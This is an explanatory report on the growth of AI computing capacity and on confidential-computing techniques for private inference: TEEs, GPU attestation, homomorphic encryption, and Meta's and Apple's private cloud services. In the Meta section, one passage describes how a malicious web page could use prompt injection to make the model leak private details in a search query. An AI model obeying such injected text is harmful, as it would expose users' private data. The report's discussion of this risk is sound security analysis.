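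Neighbours object to data centres because of noise, water use, turbine exhaust and the prospect of higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of US projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that sum was for delayed projects. The count is a poor measure of lost capacity, because a developer that one county rejects can often build in another. Opposition would slow national growth much more if states or regional grid operators also restricted data centres.

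### Chips and memory

To make an AI chip, a manufacturer has to package a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and few factories can do this. According to Epoch AI, packaging and HBM limited the output of AI chips in 2025, but the supply of processor dies did not.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory, which competes with HBM for factory space. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows the price of one common type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects supply to improve substantially when new factories open in 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that there would be no relief until 2028.

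TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes demand as exceeding supply.

For several years AI could grow by taking factory capacity from other products. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that AI chips used about 15% of the relevant capacity in May 2025. Going from 15% to 100% takes 2.7 doublings, after which growth would have to come from new factories and better chips. Chip supply is probably the hardest limit to overcome quickly, because an AI company can buy gas turbines if it lacks a grid connection but has no substitute for a memory factory.

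China shows how much chip supply matters. It has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). One of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei chips and has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Capital spending

Capital spending by the hyperscalers quadrupled in the three years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, as Epoch AI had projected (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, June 2026). Spending grew about 60% a year, much more slowly than computing power. Chips have become cheaper per operation, and AI has taken a larger share of the budgets.

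AI companies' own spending has grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their expansion from the cash their businesses generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their reserves, so growth would depend on investors' confidence. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

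Cost could begin to limit growth in computing capacity within a few years. If the record for site power keeps doubling every ten months and the cost per gigawatt stays the same, the record site of early 2028 would have about 3.1 GW and cost about $100 billion. Spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. If that spending grew by 60% a year while the economy grew by 5%, it would reach about 7.5% of GDP by early 2030. AI companies would need far higher revenues to justify that much investment.

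### Communication delay

Training adjusts a model in a series of steps, each of which must finish before the next starts. Adding chips can't shorten a step indefinitely, because signals between chips take time. A company can instead use more chips to process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount, the extra text improves each adjustment very little.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that communication delay would prevent training runs larger than 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The low end is about 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so shortages of power, chips and money should limit training runs long before delay does.

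### Proposed capacity and finished sites

The five largest projects on Epoch AI's list are due to have 9.1 GW of IT power when complete. About 2.7 GW of that (29%) is running, according to the latest figures for each project. This sample favours projects that are further along, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Company announcements cover many projects at an earlier stage.

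OpenAI's Stargate programme had a wider gap. Of its eight sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, only Abilene had any computing power. Most of the others were still under construction, and some were not due to open until 2027 or later.

Near-term forecasts have been much more reliable. In June, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to have 820,000 H100-equivalents within weeks, Fairwater Atlanta 740,000 and Abilene a million by November. Its late November estimates were 818,000, 769,000 and 1,019,000 respectively. Meta's Prometheus had 770,000, short of the million expected by October, while Colossus 2 exceeded its forecast of 1.1 million by about a third. Epoch AI produced both the forecasts and the later estimates using similar methods, so they would share any systematic error.

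### How computing power relates to capability

Training with more computing power produces a better model, other things being equal. Better algorithms and data have a similar effect, because they let a company reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers use this saving to measure software progress, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A new method that needs half the operations for the same result counts as a twofold gain.

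*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. Redwood Research had guessed 4.5-fold in May 2025 and was open to much higher figures. The gains come from sources that are hard to separate, including better training data and better reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

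Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some models had used considerably less (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This is a problem for laws that use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold.

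Kaplan's claim fits the sixfold estimate if training runs have grown slowly. A sixfold gain from algorithms is 2.6 doublings. If training compute grew fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, algorithms would account for about 53% of the combined progress. If it grew only 1.7-fold, as the largest known run has since Grok 4, the algorithms' share would be 77%.

Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, and "most" allows exceptions. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to McCandlish's clarification, which backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*. But in a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If Fable 5.2 used fewer than 10²⁶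 operations, Anthropic reached a higher score with about a tenth of the training compute, but if it was one of the exceptions, the difference in compute could be much smaller.

Algorithmic gains also come partly from greater computing power, because some methods help only in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer reduced the compute needed about 6-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold in runs of 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated a 91-fold saving at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. If training runs had stayed small, the Transformer would have looked much less important.

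Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own measurements very little. He assumes they measure progress every few months, so their training runs don't grow much between measurements. This is a guess about private practice, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle it. If he is right, Anthropic's recent gains would mostly have happened without larger training runs, although earlier growth in computing power may have made them possible.

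### Why companies still want more computing power

Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better algorithm means testing many ideas, most of which fail, and each test uses chips. So a small final training run can depend on a large programme of experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

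software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, quadrupling research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast even if labour stays the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have increased its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers. Allowing for that brings AI's share below 50%. The result depends on an assumption about how Anthropic divides its computing power, which the company doesn't publish. Its fourfold growth in spending makes the assumption plausible.

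Serving users takes computing power too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the output of all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If they all ran the open model Kimi K2.6, they could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000-token prompts, which are typical of some agents. These estimates account for real inefficiencies because Epoch AI calibrated its calculations on 111 benchmark runs.

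Epoch AI estimated that demand was 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. For short prompts, supply was five times the highest demand estimate, but at those rates the surplus would disappear in about 18 months. For long prompts, demand may already have exceeded supply. The demand estimates are rough, and one assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as engineers at Apple or Meta. Tenfold growth also can't continue for long if supply limits it. A shortage would raise prices and push many users towards smaller models.

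### How earlier forecasts have fared

Hardware forecasts have held up well, though some were too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year and their computing performance every nine months. At those rates, growth from Colossus 1, which had about 300 MW and 200,000 chips in March 2025, would reach about 950 MW and 930,000 H100-equivalents by late November 2026. Epoch AI estimated 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. The difference in power is within the margin of error, but the difference in computing performance probably isn't.

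Sevilla and colleagues expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW to be possible by 2030. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle both passed 1 GW in 2026. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI concluded in a later study of AI in 2030, for Google DeepMind, that companies could probably overcome every bottleneck it examined. Redwood Research expected growth in computing to slow around 2029 because of limited investment or factory capacity. The hyperscalers' shrinking cash surplus and the memory shortage are early signs of these two limits, but neither has yet stopped the growth.

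Training runs are further from the forecasts. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 200 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. To reach that size by the end of 2030, the largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, twice the recent rate. The forecast covered what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to do, and companies currently seem to get more from using their chips for research and serving models than from a single enormous run.

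## What does confidential computing protect, and how does it work?

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the data centre and on the operator's disks, but a model can't compute on data encrypted in the ordinary way. The prompt, the KV cache and the answer are therefore all readable in memory while the model is working. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a private inference service, researchers have shown that a prompt can be reconstructed from the contents of the cache alone.

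Anyone who controls a machine can read its memory. In a cloud, the administrators have this access, and so do the host operating system and the hypervisor, which is the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. Confidential computing is meant to block this access by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Whom a TEE keeps out

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that security engineers distinguish confidentiality, integrity and availability. A trusted execution environment (TEE) aims to prevent outsiders from reading the data (confidentiality) or tampering with the computation (integrity). It does not protect availability, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

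The designers of NVIDIA's system assume a powerful attacker, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University. The attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware. The attacker may also watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, try to install different GPU firmware, or move a GPU from one virtual machine to another.

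Confidential computing isn't designed to stop denial of service or someone cutting open a chip package to probe the wires inside. Intel and AMD also exclude some attacks that use hardware attached to the memory wiring. Many side channels remain open. For example, the operator can still see when a request arrives, how long the GPU works on it and how large the encrypted reply is.

A TEE does not protect data from the software inside it. If the inference program writes every prompt to an outside log, the TEE will not stop it. The hardware and software that must behave correctly make up the trusted computing base. For a private chatbot, this base includes the CPU and GPU with their firmware, plus the operating system, GPU driver and inference program inside the TEE. It excludes the hypervisor and the host operating system, because the TEE is designed to protect data from them. A smaller base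 has fewer places for bugs. Intel's older SGX technology keeps the base small by isolating part of a single program, but NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine.

### How a CPU isolates a virtual machine

A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. Intel supports confidential VMs with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD supports them with SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Both technologies combine memory encryption, page protection, measurement and attestation.

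The processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary encryption key and keeps it from the host. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, so programs run as usual. A hypervisor that copies the VM's memory gets only ciphertext. The processor also hides the VM's registers whenever it pauses the VM to run something else.

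Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose a VM locks an account after five wrong passwords and keeps the count in memory. A hostile hypervisor could save the encrypted page while the count is zero and put it back after every fourth guess, without decrypting it.

SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records, for every page of physical memory, which VM owns the page and the page's address within that VM. The processor checks the table and blocks the host from writing to the VM's pages. TDX instead puts a small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the VM. The hypervisor still controls how much memory the VM gets, but only the module can change the map from the VM's private addresses to physical memory.

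A confidential VM must share some memory with the host to use a disk or a network. It marks some pages as shared, and its software encrypts anything sensitive before copying it there.

All this would be of little use if the operator could start the VM with spying software already inside. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of what the host loads. It uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value, here 384 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. In simplified form, the measurement grows with each component:

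new measurement = hash(old measurement ‖ hash of next component)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Because each result feeds into the next, changing one byte of one component, or loading the same components in a different order, gives a different final value. TDX also has four registers that software in the VM can extend in this way after launch, for example with the fingerprint of the inference program. The software cannot set these registers to a chosen value.

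For attestation, the hardware uses a key certified by the manufacturer to sign a report containing the measurement. The VM starts without secrets and receives them only after someone has checked the report. Until then, a model's developer can withhold the key that decrypts the parameters, and a user can withhold the prompt.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose someone's phone is about to send a medical question to a model in a confidential VM.

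1. The server's software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the VM. The private key never leaves.
2. The phone sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The server hashes the nonce together with its public key and asks the processor for an attestation report that includes the result. Both TDX and SEV-SNP reserve a 64-byte field for such data.
4. The hardware signs the report. With TDX, a separate Intel program does the final signing, and Intel calls the signed result a quote.
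5. A verifier, which may run on the phone or at a service that the user trusts, makes the comparisons in the table.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the question so that only the holder of the private key can read it, and sends it.

| Item in the report | What the verifier compares it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Certificates that lead back to Intel or AMD | The report is forged |
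| Firmware versions | The manufacturer's list of versions and known flaws | The processor has a security hole |
| Debug setting | "Off" | The host may be able to read the VM's memory |
| Measurement | The published fingerprint of the approved software | The server is running something else |
| 64-byte field | The hash of the phone's nonce and the server's public key | The report is old or belongs to another server |

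Without the last comparison, the operator could pass on a genuine report from a confidential VM but substitute its own public key. The phone would then encrypt the question with that key, and the operator could read it.

The client in *OpenPcc* makes similar checks before it sends a prompt. A gateway keeps a copy of the signed evidence, so the server doesn't need to produce a new report for every request. This saves time, but the evidence is slightly old. Even a fresh report mainly describes what the host loaded at the start, so the measurement may stay the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running software.

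A matching measurement shows only which software is running. Someone still has to read the source code to see what it does, and confirm that compiling it gives the published fingerprint. The user must also trust whoever certifies the hardware. *OpenPcc* argues that this should not be the company that runs the service, since it could vouch for itself. When an AI company uses Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, those manufacturers certify the hardware.

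### Extending the protection to the GPU

A confidential VM normally protects only data in the CPU and its memory. The GPU is a separate device connected over PCIe, the standard link for add-on hardware, and the host can ordinarily read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 generation, called Hopper, was the first to offer a confidential mode commercially. NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works internally, but Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it by recording how the driver communicates with an H100 attached to a confidential VM on an AMD processor.

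The GPU begins with a secure boot. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU's management processor before starting it. An operator therefore can't simply load modified firmware that copies out users' data.

Next, the GPU and the driver inside the VM use a standard protocol, SPDM, to agree on a shared secret, even though the host carries their messages. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from the secret, 32 of which belong to the engines that copy data, with separate keys for each direction. Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects any old message that an attacker resends.

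The GPU then closes most of its memory to the host. Its computing units can work on code and data in this protected region, but a firewall blocks access over PCIe. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16 MB register space in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 0.02% did (1,042 locations). NVIDIA has not published what those locations do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them open is safe.

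With both firewalls up, the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory and the host cannot read the GPU's protected memory, so prompts pass through a staging buffer in shared memory. Software in the VM encrypts the prompt and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. The answer returns through shared memory, with the GPU encrypting it and the VM decrypting it.

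The evidence for this path is less direct than for the boot process or the firewall. The part of NVIDIA's software that handles model data is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues call their account of it speculation. A test in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) supports their account. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) from a GPU to a confidential VM and monitored the decryption routine. The routine ran 17,505 times and handled 8.44 GiB, so essentially all the copied data had crossed the link in encrypted form.

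The host can still learn something about what the GPU is doing. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found message headers, queue positions and certain completion signals unencrypted in shared memory. The time some transfers took also depended on their size. None of this directly reveals the words of a prompt. A host could also repeat or skip some commands by altering the headers.

The GPU has its own attestation. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each chip and certifies it. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The verifier compares these records with two signed lists of approved values that it downloads from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the GPU's firmware. It also checks with NVIDIA that every certificate in the chain is still valid. It uses its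 own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The driver does not send work to the GPU until the user or the verification software marks it as ready, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). A GPU in debugging mode skips that step but fails attestation.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together, because a CPU report alone would not prove that the attached GPU was genuine or had its protection switched on. The VM receives secrets such as the key to the model only after this check.

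### What stays unencrypted

Published sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *OpenPcc* describes it as encrypted, and Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted everywhere, including in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues, however, say that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them.

Gu and colleagues are right that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, and the evidence suggests the same of Blackwell, the next generation. Asad and Grunseid's list of what the confidential mode encrypts on a Blackwell B200 includes PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between GPUs, but not the memory. In the broader statements, "encrypted" is best read as "protected".

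The firewall keeps the host's software out of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To reach this memory, an attacker with physical access would have to open the chip package, which would probably destroy the chip. A smaller Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, has its memory chips outside the package, where they are easier to reach. NVIDIA says this GPU encrypts traffic to its memory, but makes no such statement about the B200.

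The links between GPUs are a second gap in Hopper's protection. A confidential VM can use eight Hopper GPUs together, but NVIDIA leaves the traffic on NVLink, its scale-up network, unencrypted to keep it fast. With tensor parallelism, partial results derived from the user's text cross these links in every layer. Someone who managed to tap the links or their switches could read or alter these results.

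Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported only one B200 per confidential VM. A user later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA now supports up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with NVLink encryption.

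The 72-GPU Blackwell racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA lists no confidential computing support for it. The GPU's confidential mode relies on a confidential VM on the CPU. Because NVIDIA pairs Grace with its GB200 and GB300 GPUs, a large part of recent capacity cannot offer the full protection described here.

Vera Rubin removes this obstacle because its Vera CPU supports confidential computing. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one TEE, with encryption between CPUs and GPUs and among all 72 GPUs. The platform also supports the TDISP standard, which lets a verified device read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly. Hardware encrypts the link, so the staging buffers are no longer needed. Operating system support is still developing. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for this kind of link encryption in February 2026.

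| Where the data is | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by TDX or SEV-SNP | Encrypted by TDX or SEV-SNP | Protected by the Vera CPU |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted link |
| Between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, up to 72 GPUs |
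| GPU memory (HBM) | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | No encryption stated, behind a firewall | No encryption stated |

The Vera Rubin column relies on NVIDIA's own description. The independent tests by Gu and colleagues covered only a single H100.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Two cryptographic methods avoid the need to trust a chip maker's TEE. In homomorphic encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, while the server computes on the ciphertext. This works because the encryption preserves arithmetic. Writing E(a) for the encryption of a, the server can compute

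E(a) + E(b) = E(a + b)

E(a) × E(b) = E(a × b)

without learning a or b. Since matrix multiplication consists of additions and multiplications, it fits this scheme well. Other steps in a language model, such as exponentials and division, do not, and developers have to replace them with approximations built from additions and multiplications. Each ciphertext also supports only a limited number of successive multiplications. The server then has to refresh it with an expensive operation called bootstrapping.

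With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user has to trust only their own device and the difficulty of a mathematical problem, but the method does not guarantee a correct answer. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn the user's data, and treats the length of the prompt as public.

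This method is very slow. On one H100, Fan and colleagues' system took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that did so in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The two systems use different approximations, so the comparison is only rough.

An H100 can read the model's 16 GB of parameters in about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for 128 unencrypted tokens takes less time than that. The two single-GPU results are about 76,000 and 20,000 times slower than this ideal, within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 given in *LLM-Redactor* (2026). These results cover only prefill. Generating an answer takes further work for every token, which *Cachemir* (2026) tries to reduce with an encrypted KV cache.

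The second method, secure multi-party computation, splits the data among several servers. To hide the number 7, for example, a device could pick the random number 52 and send it to one server, then send 55 to another. The two shares add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100, but neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. The servers can add two hidden numbers by each adding the shares it holds, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model needs a great many multiplications.

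Here the user has to trust the servers' operators not to pool their shares. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) notes that the operators must therefore be independent. Two servers controlled by one cloud company would give no protection against that company. Many designs, including the two-server system in *FuseFSS* (2026), also assume that both servers follow the protocol.

The cryptographic system PUMA, using three servers, took about five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. PUMA is an older system, but the survey reports that cryptographic methods are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

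Some newer figures look much better but are not directly comparable. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop can use a 400-billion-parameter model on a remote server at 7 to 15 tokens per second, in a mode that only verifies the server's arithmetic and does not hide the prompt.

| Method | Whom the user must trust to keep the prompt secret | Cost for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | The chip makers and the software inside the TEE | About 1–3% lower throughput on well-configured Blackwell servers (Asad and Grunseid) |
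| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody beyond the user's own device, if the mathematics holds | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 (You and colleagues) |
| Multi-party computation | Server operators, not to collude | About 5 minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model (PUMA) |

Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. On BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, You et al. cut the time on one GPU from a previously reported 602 seconds to 24.6. Another speedup of that size would cut Llama's 94.5 seconds to about four, still roughly 800 times slower than the ideal unencrypted run. For now, companies that want to serve large models privately have little choice but to use TEEs.

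## How do companies use it to answer requests privately?

Meta, Apple and Google run services that use large models to process people's private data in data centres. Each company promises that nobody there, including its own staff, can read the data. Meta's service handles WhatsApp messages, Apple's takes requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Google's supports features on its Pixel phones.

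The companies combine a trusted execution environment (TEE) with anonymous routing and a transparency log. Anonymous routing hides who is asking, because an operator that knew could send that person's requests to a server it had tampered with and leave everyone else's alone. The transparency log is a public record of approved software. The user's device checks the server against this record, because the operator could otherwise load software that copies every prompt.

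### One request through Meta's Private Processing

Someone returning to a busy WhatsApp group might ask for a summary of the unread messages. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta's servers normally pass them on without being able to read them. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a model in Meta's data centre can summarise them anyway.

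The phone first gets an anonymous credential, a token proving that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying which one. Each credential works only a limited number of times, which keeps strangers from using up Meta's GPU capacity. Meta could identify users by issuing each one's tokens under a different key, so phones fetch the key for checking tokens from an outside company, Fastly.

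Next, the phone encrypts its request so that only Meta's gateway can open the outer layer, and sends it to a relay run by Fastly. Fastly can see the phone's IP address but can't read the request. The relay removes the address before forwarding the request to Meta, so Meta doesn't know where it came from. This technique, called Oblivious HTTP, fails if the two companies pool their records.

For some features, the relay hides the user's IP address only while Meta's system chooses a server. The phone then connects directly to that server, and Meta may see the address. To make it difficult to target a user, Meta picks servers at random from a pool of a minimum size and limits retries. Otherwise, it could keep dropping someone's connection until they reached a particular machine.

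The phone then opens an attested session with a confidential VM on an AMD processor. The app has AMD's root key and the oldest acceptable firmware versions built in, so Meta can't pass off an ordinary server as a protected one. The VM, rather than the phone, checks the NVIDIA H100 GPU at startup and shuts down if the check fails.

The phone also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has logged and signed the software's fingerprint. If Meta made a special version to spy on one person, it would have to log that version too. The signatures expire after weeks for the VM's base software and after months for the models, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours. Together, these measures prevent an operator from going back to an old version with a known security hole.

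Meta's log is a simple list, which gives weaker protection than the Merkle tree many transparency logs use. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all entries into a single value, so anyone who has kept an earlier value can detect whether an old entry has changed or disappeared. Outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to keep Meta's list intact. Meta also withholds some of what it logs. Eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but not the models or their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words.

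Once the chosen TEE passes the phone's checks, the phone encrypts the messages with a key that only the two of them hold. A program called the orchestrator receives the messages and passes them to models in other TEEs over connections that it attests in the same way. The orchestrator has no database, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every new message. Meta also turns off any KV cache that would outlast a request. An attacker who breaks into a server therefore can't read past conversations there. However, each VM serves several users, so a break-in could expose whatever the VM is processing at the time.

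The server encrypts the summary with a key that only it and the phone hold. The summary may travel back through the relay or WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers, neither of which can read it.

### What still leaves Meta's protected machines

| What leaves | Contents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | Words the model chooses, based on the prompt and the conversation | 100 characters per query, five queries per prompt |
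| Logs | Approved messages, error types, redacted error details | Attested filters for text logs; redaction rules in the application |
| Metrics | Counters, processor and memory use, GPU temperature and power | Numbers only, at a coarse time resolution |
| Remote diagnostics | Results of a small set of fixed commands | Rate limits on some commands |

Web searches are the biggest privacy gap. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, but five queries can hold 500 characters, enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. Users can see the exact queries afterwards and turn web search off.

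Searches also weaken one of Meta's security arguments. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a model's input that overrides its instructions. Meta says such an attack exposes nothing to outsiders because its features share no data with anyone else. Yet a malicious web page in the search results could make the model put private details in its next query. In the same document, Meta gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries. The damage would probably be small, since the query goes to Meta and the search company, not the page's author.

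The logs and metrics are less worrying. A VM can export logs freely during startup until it creates the keys for user sessions. After that, its text logs can contain only message patterns that Meta has approved. The VM exports numerical counters unfiltered, although they can reveal details such as the length of an answer. Meta relies on its engineers to review the counters for such leaks.

Users can also record their own requests, though this feature is off by default. The report lists the messages the phone sent, the answer, any searches and the attestation evidence, so a researcher can compare them with the public log.

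### Apple's five requirements

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers built with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements, and Meta's principles closely resemble them.

The first is stateless computation, which means a server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Each server creates a new random key for its data storage at every restart and never saves the key, so any leftover data becomes unreadable.

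Apple also wants enforceable guarantees, which depend on technology and not on staff following rules. In an ordinary cloud service, a load balancer that decrypts traffic might record thousands of requests while engineers investigate a fault. Apple's load balancers never have the keys to decrypt requests, because the user's device encrypts each one directly to servers whose attestation it has checked.

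The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, means that even an administrator dealing with an emergency must not be able to see users' data. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only metrics and log entries that it has defined in advance can leave a server.

Non-targetability means that an attacker who controls one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. Like Meta, Apple uses an outside relay to hide IP addresses and a credential that doesn't identify the user. The credential relies on RSA blind signatures, which let a server sign a number without seeing it. The signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by n:

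device sends: m × rᵉ

server returns: (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

device removes r and keeps: mᵈ

In a small example, n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, the token is 7 and the random number is 3. The device sends 24, the remainder when 7 × 3³ = 189 is divided by 55. The server returns 29, and the device recovers the signature 28, since 28 × 3 leaves a remainder of 29. Anyone can confirm that the signature is valid, because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7. When the device later presents 7 and 28, the server can't link them to the 24 and 29 exchanged earlier. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

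The device also encrypts each request for only a subset of the servers. If 50 out of 10,000 servers could decrypt each request, an attacker who controlled one server could read about 0.5% of the traffic, but couldn't choose whose. The load balancer suggests the subset but doesn't know who sent the request.

Apple also tries to protect its servers from physical attacks. It photographs server components at high resolution during manufacture, fits a tamper switch and checks the machines again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) published a report in which Ernst & Young examined its controls over preparing these servers during the year to April 2026.

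The last requirement is verifiable transparency. Apple promises to publish the software image of every production version within 90 days of logging it, and devices won't send data to a server unless its software is in the log. Unlike Meta's log, Apple's is cryptographically tamper-proof, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. Researchers can also run a slightly modified version of the software on a Mac.

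On its own servers, though, Apple designs the chips, writes the operating system, runs the machines and certifies them. *OpenPcc* argues against this arrangement. Researchers can check Apple's published software, but for the hardware they mostly have to rely on Apple and the observers it invites.

### Apple's move to Google's data centres

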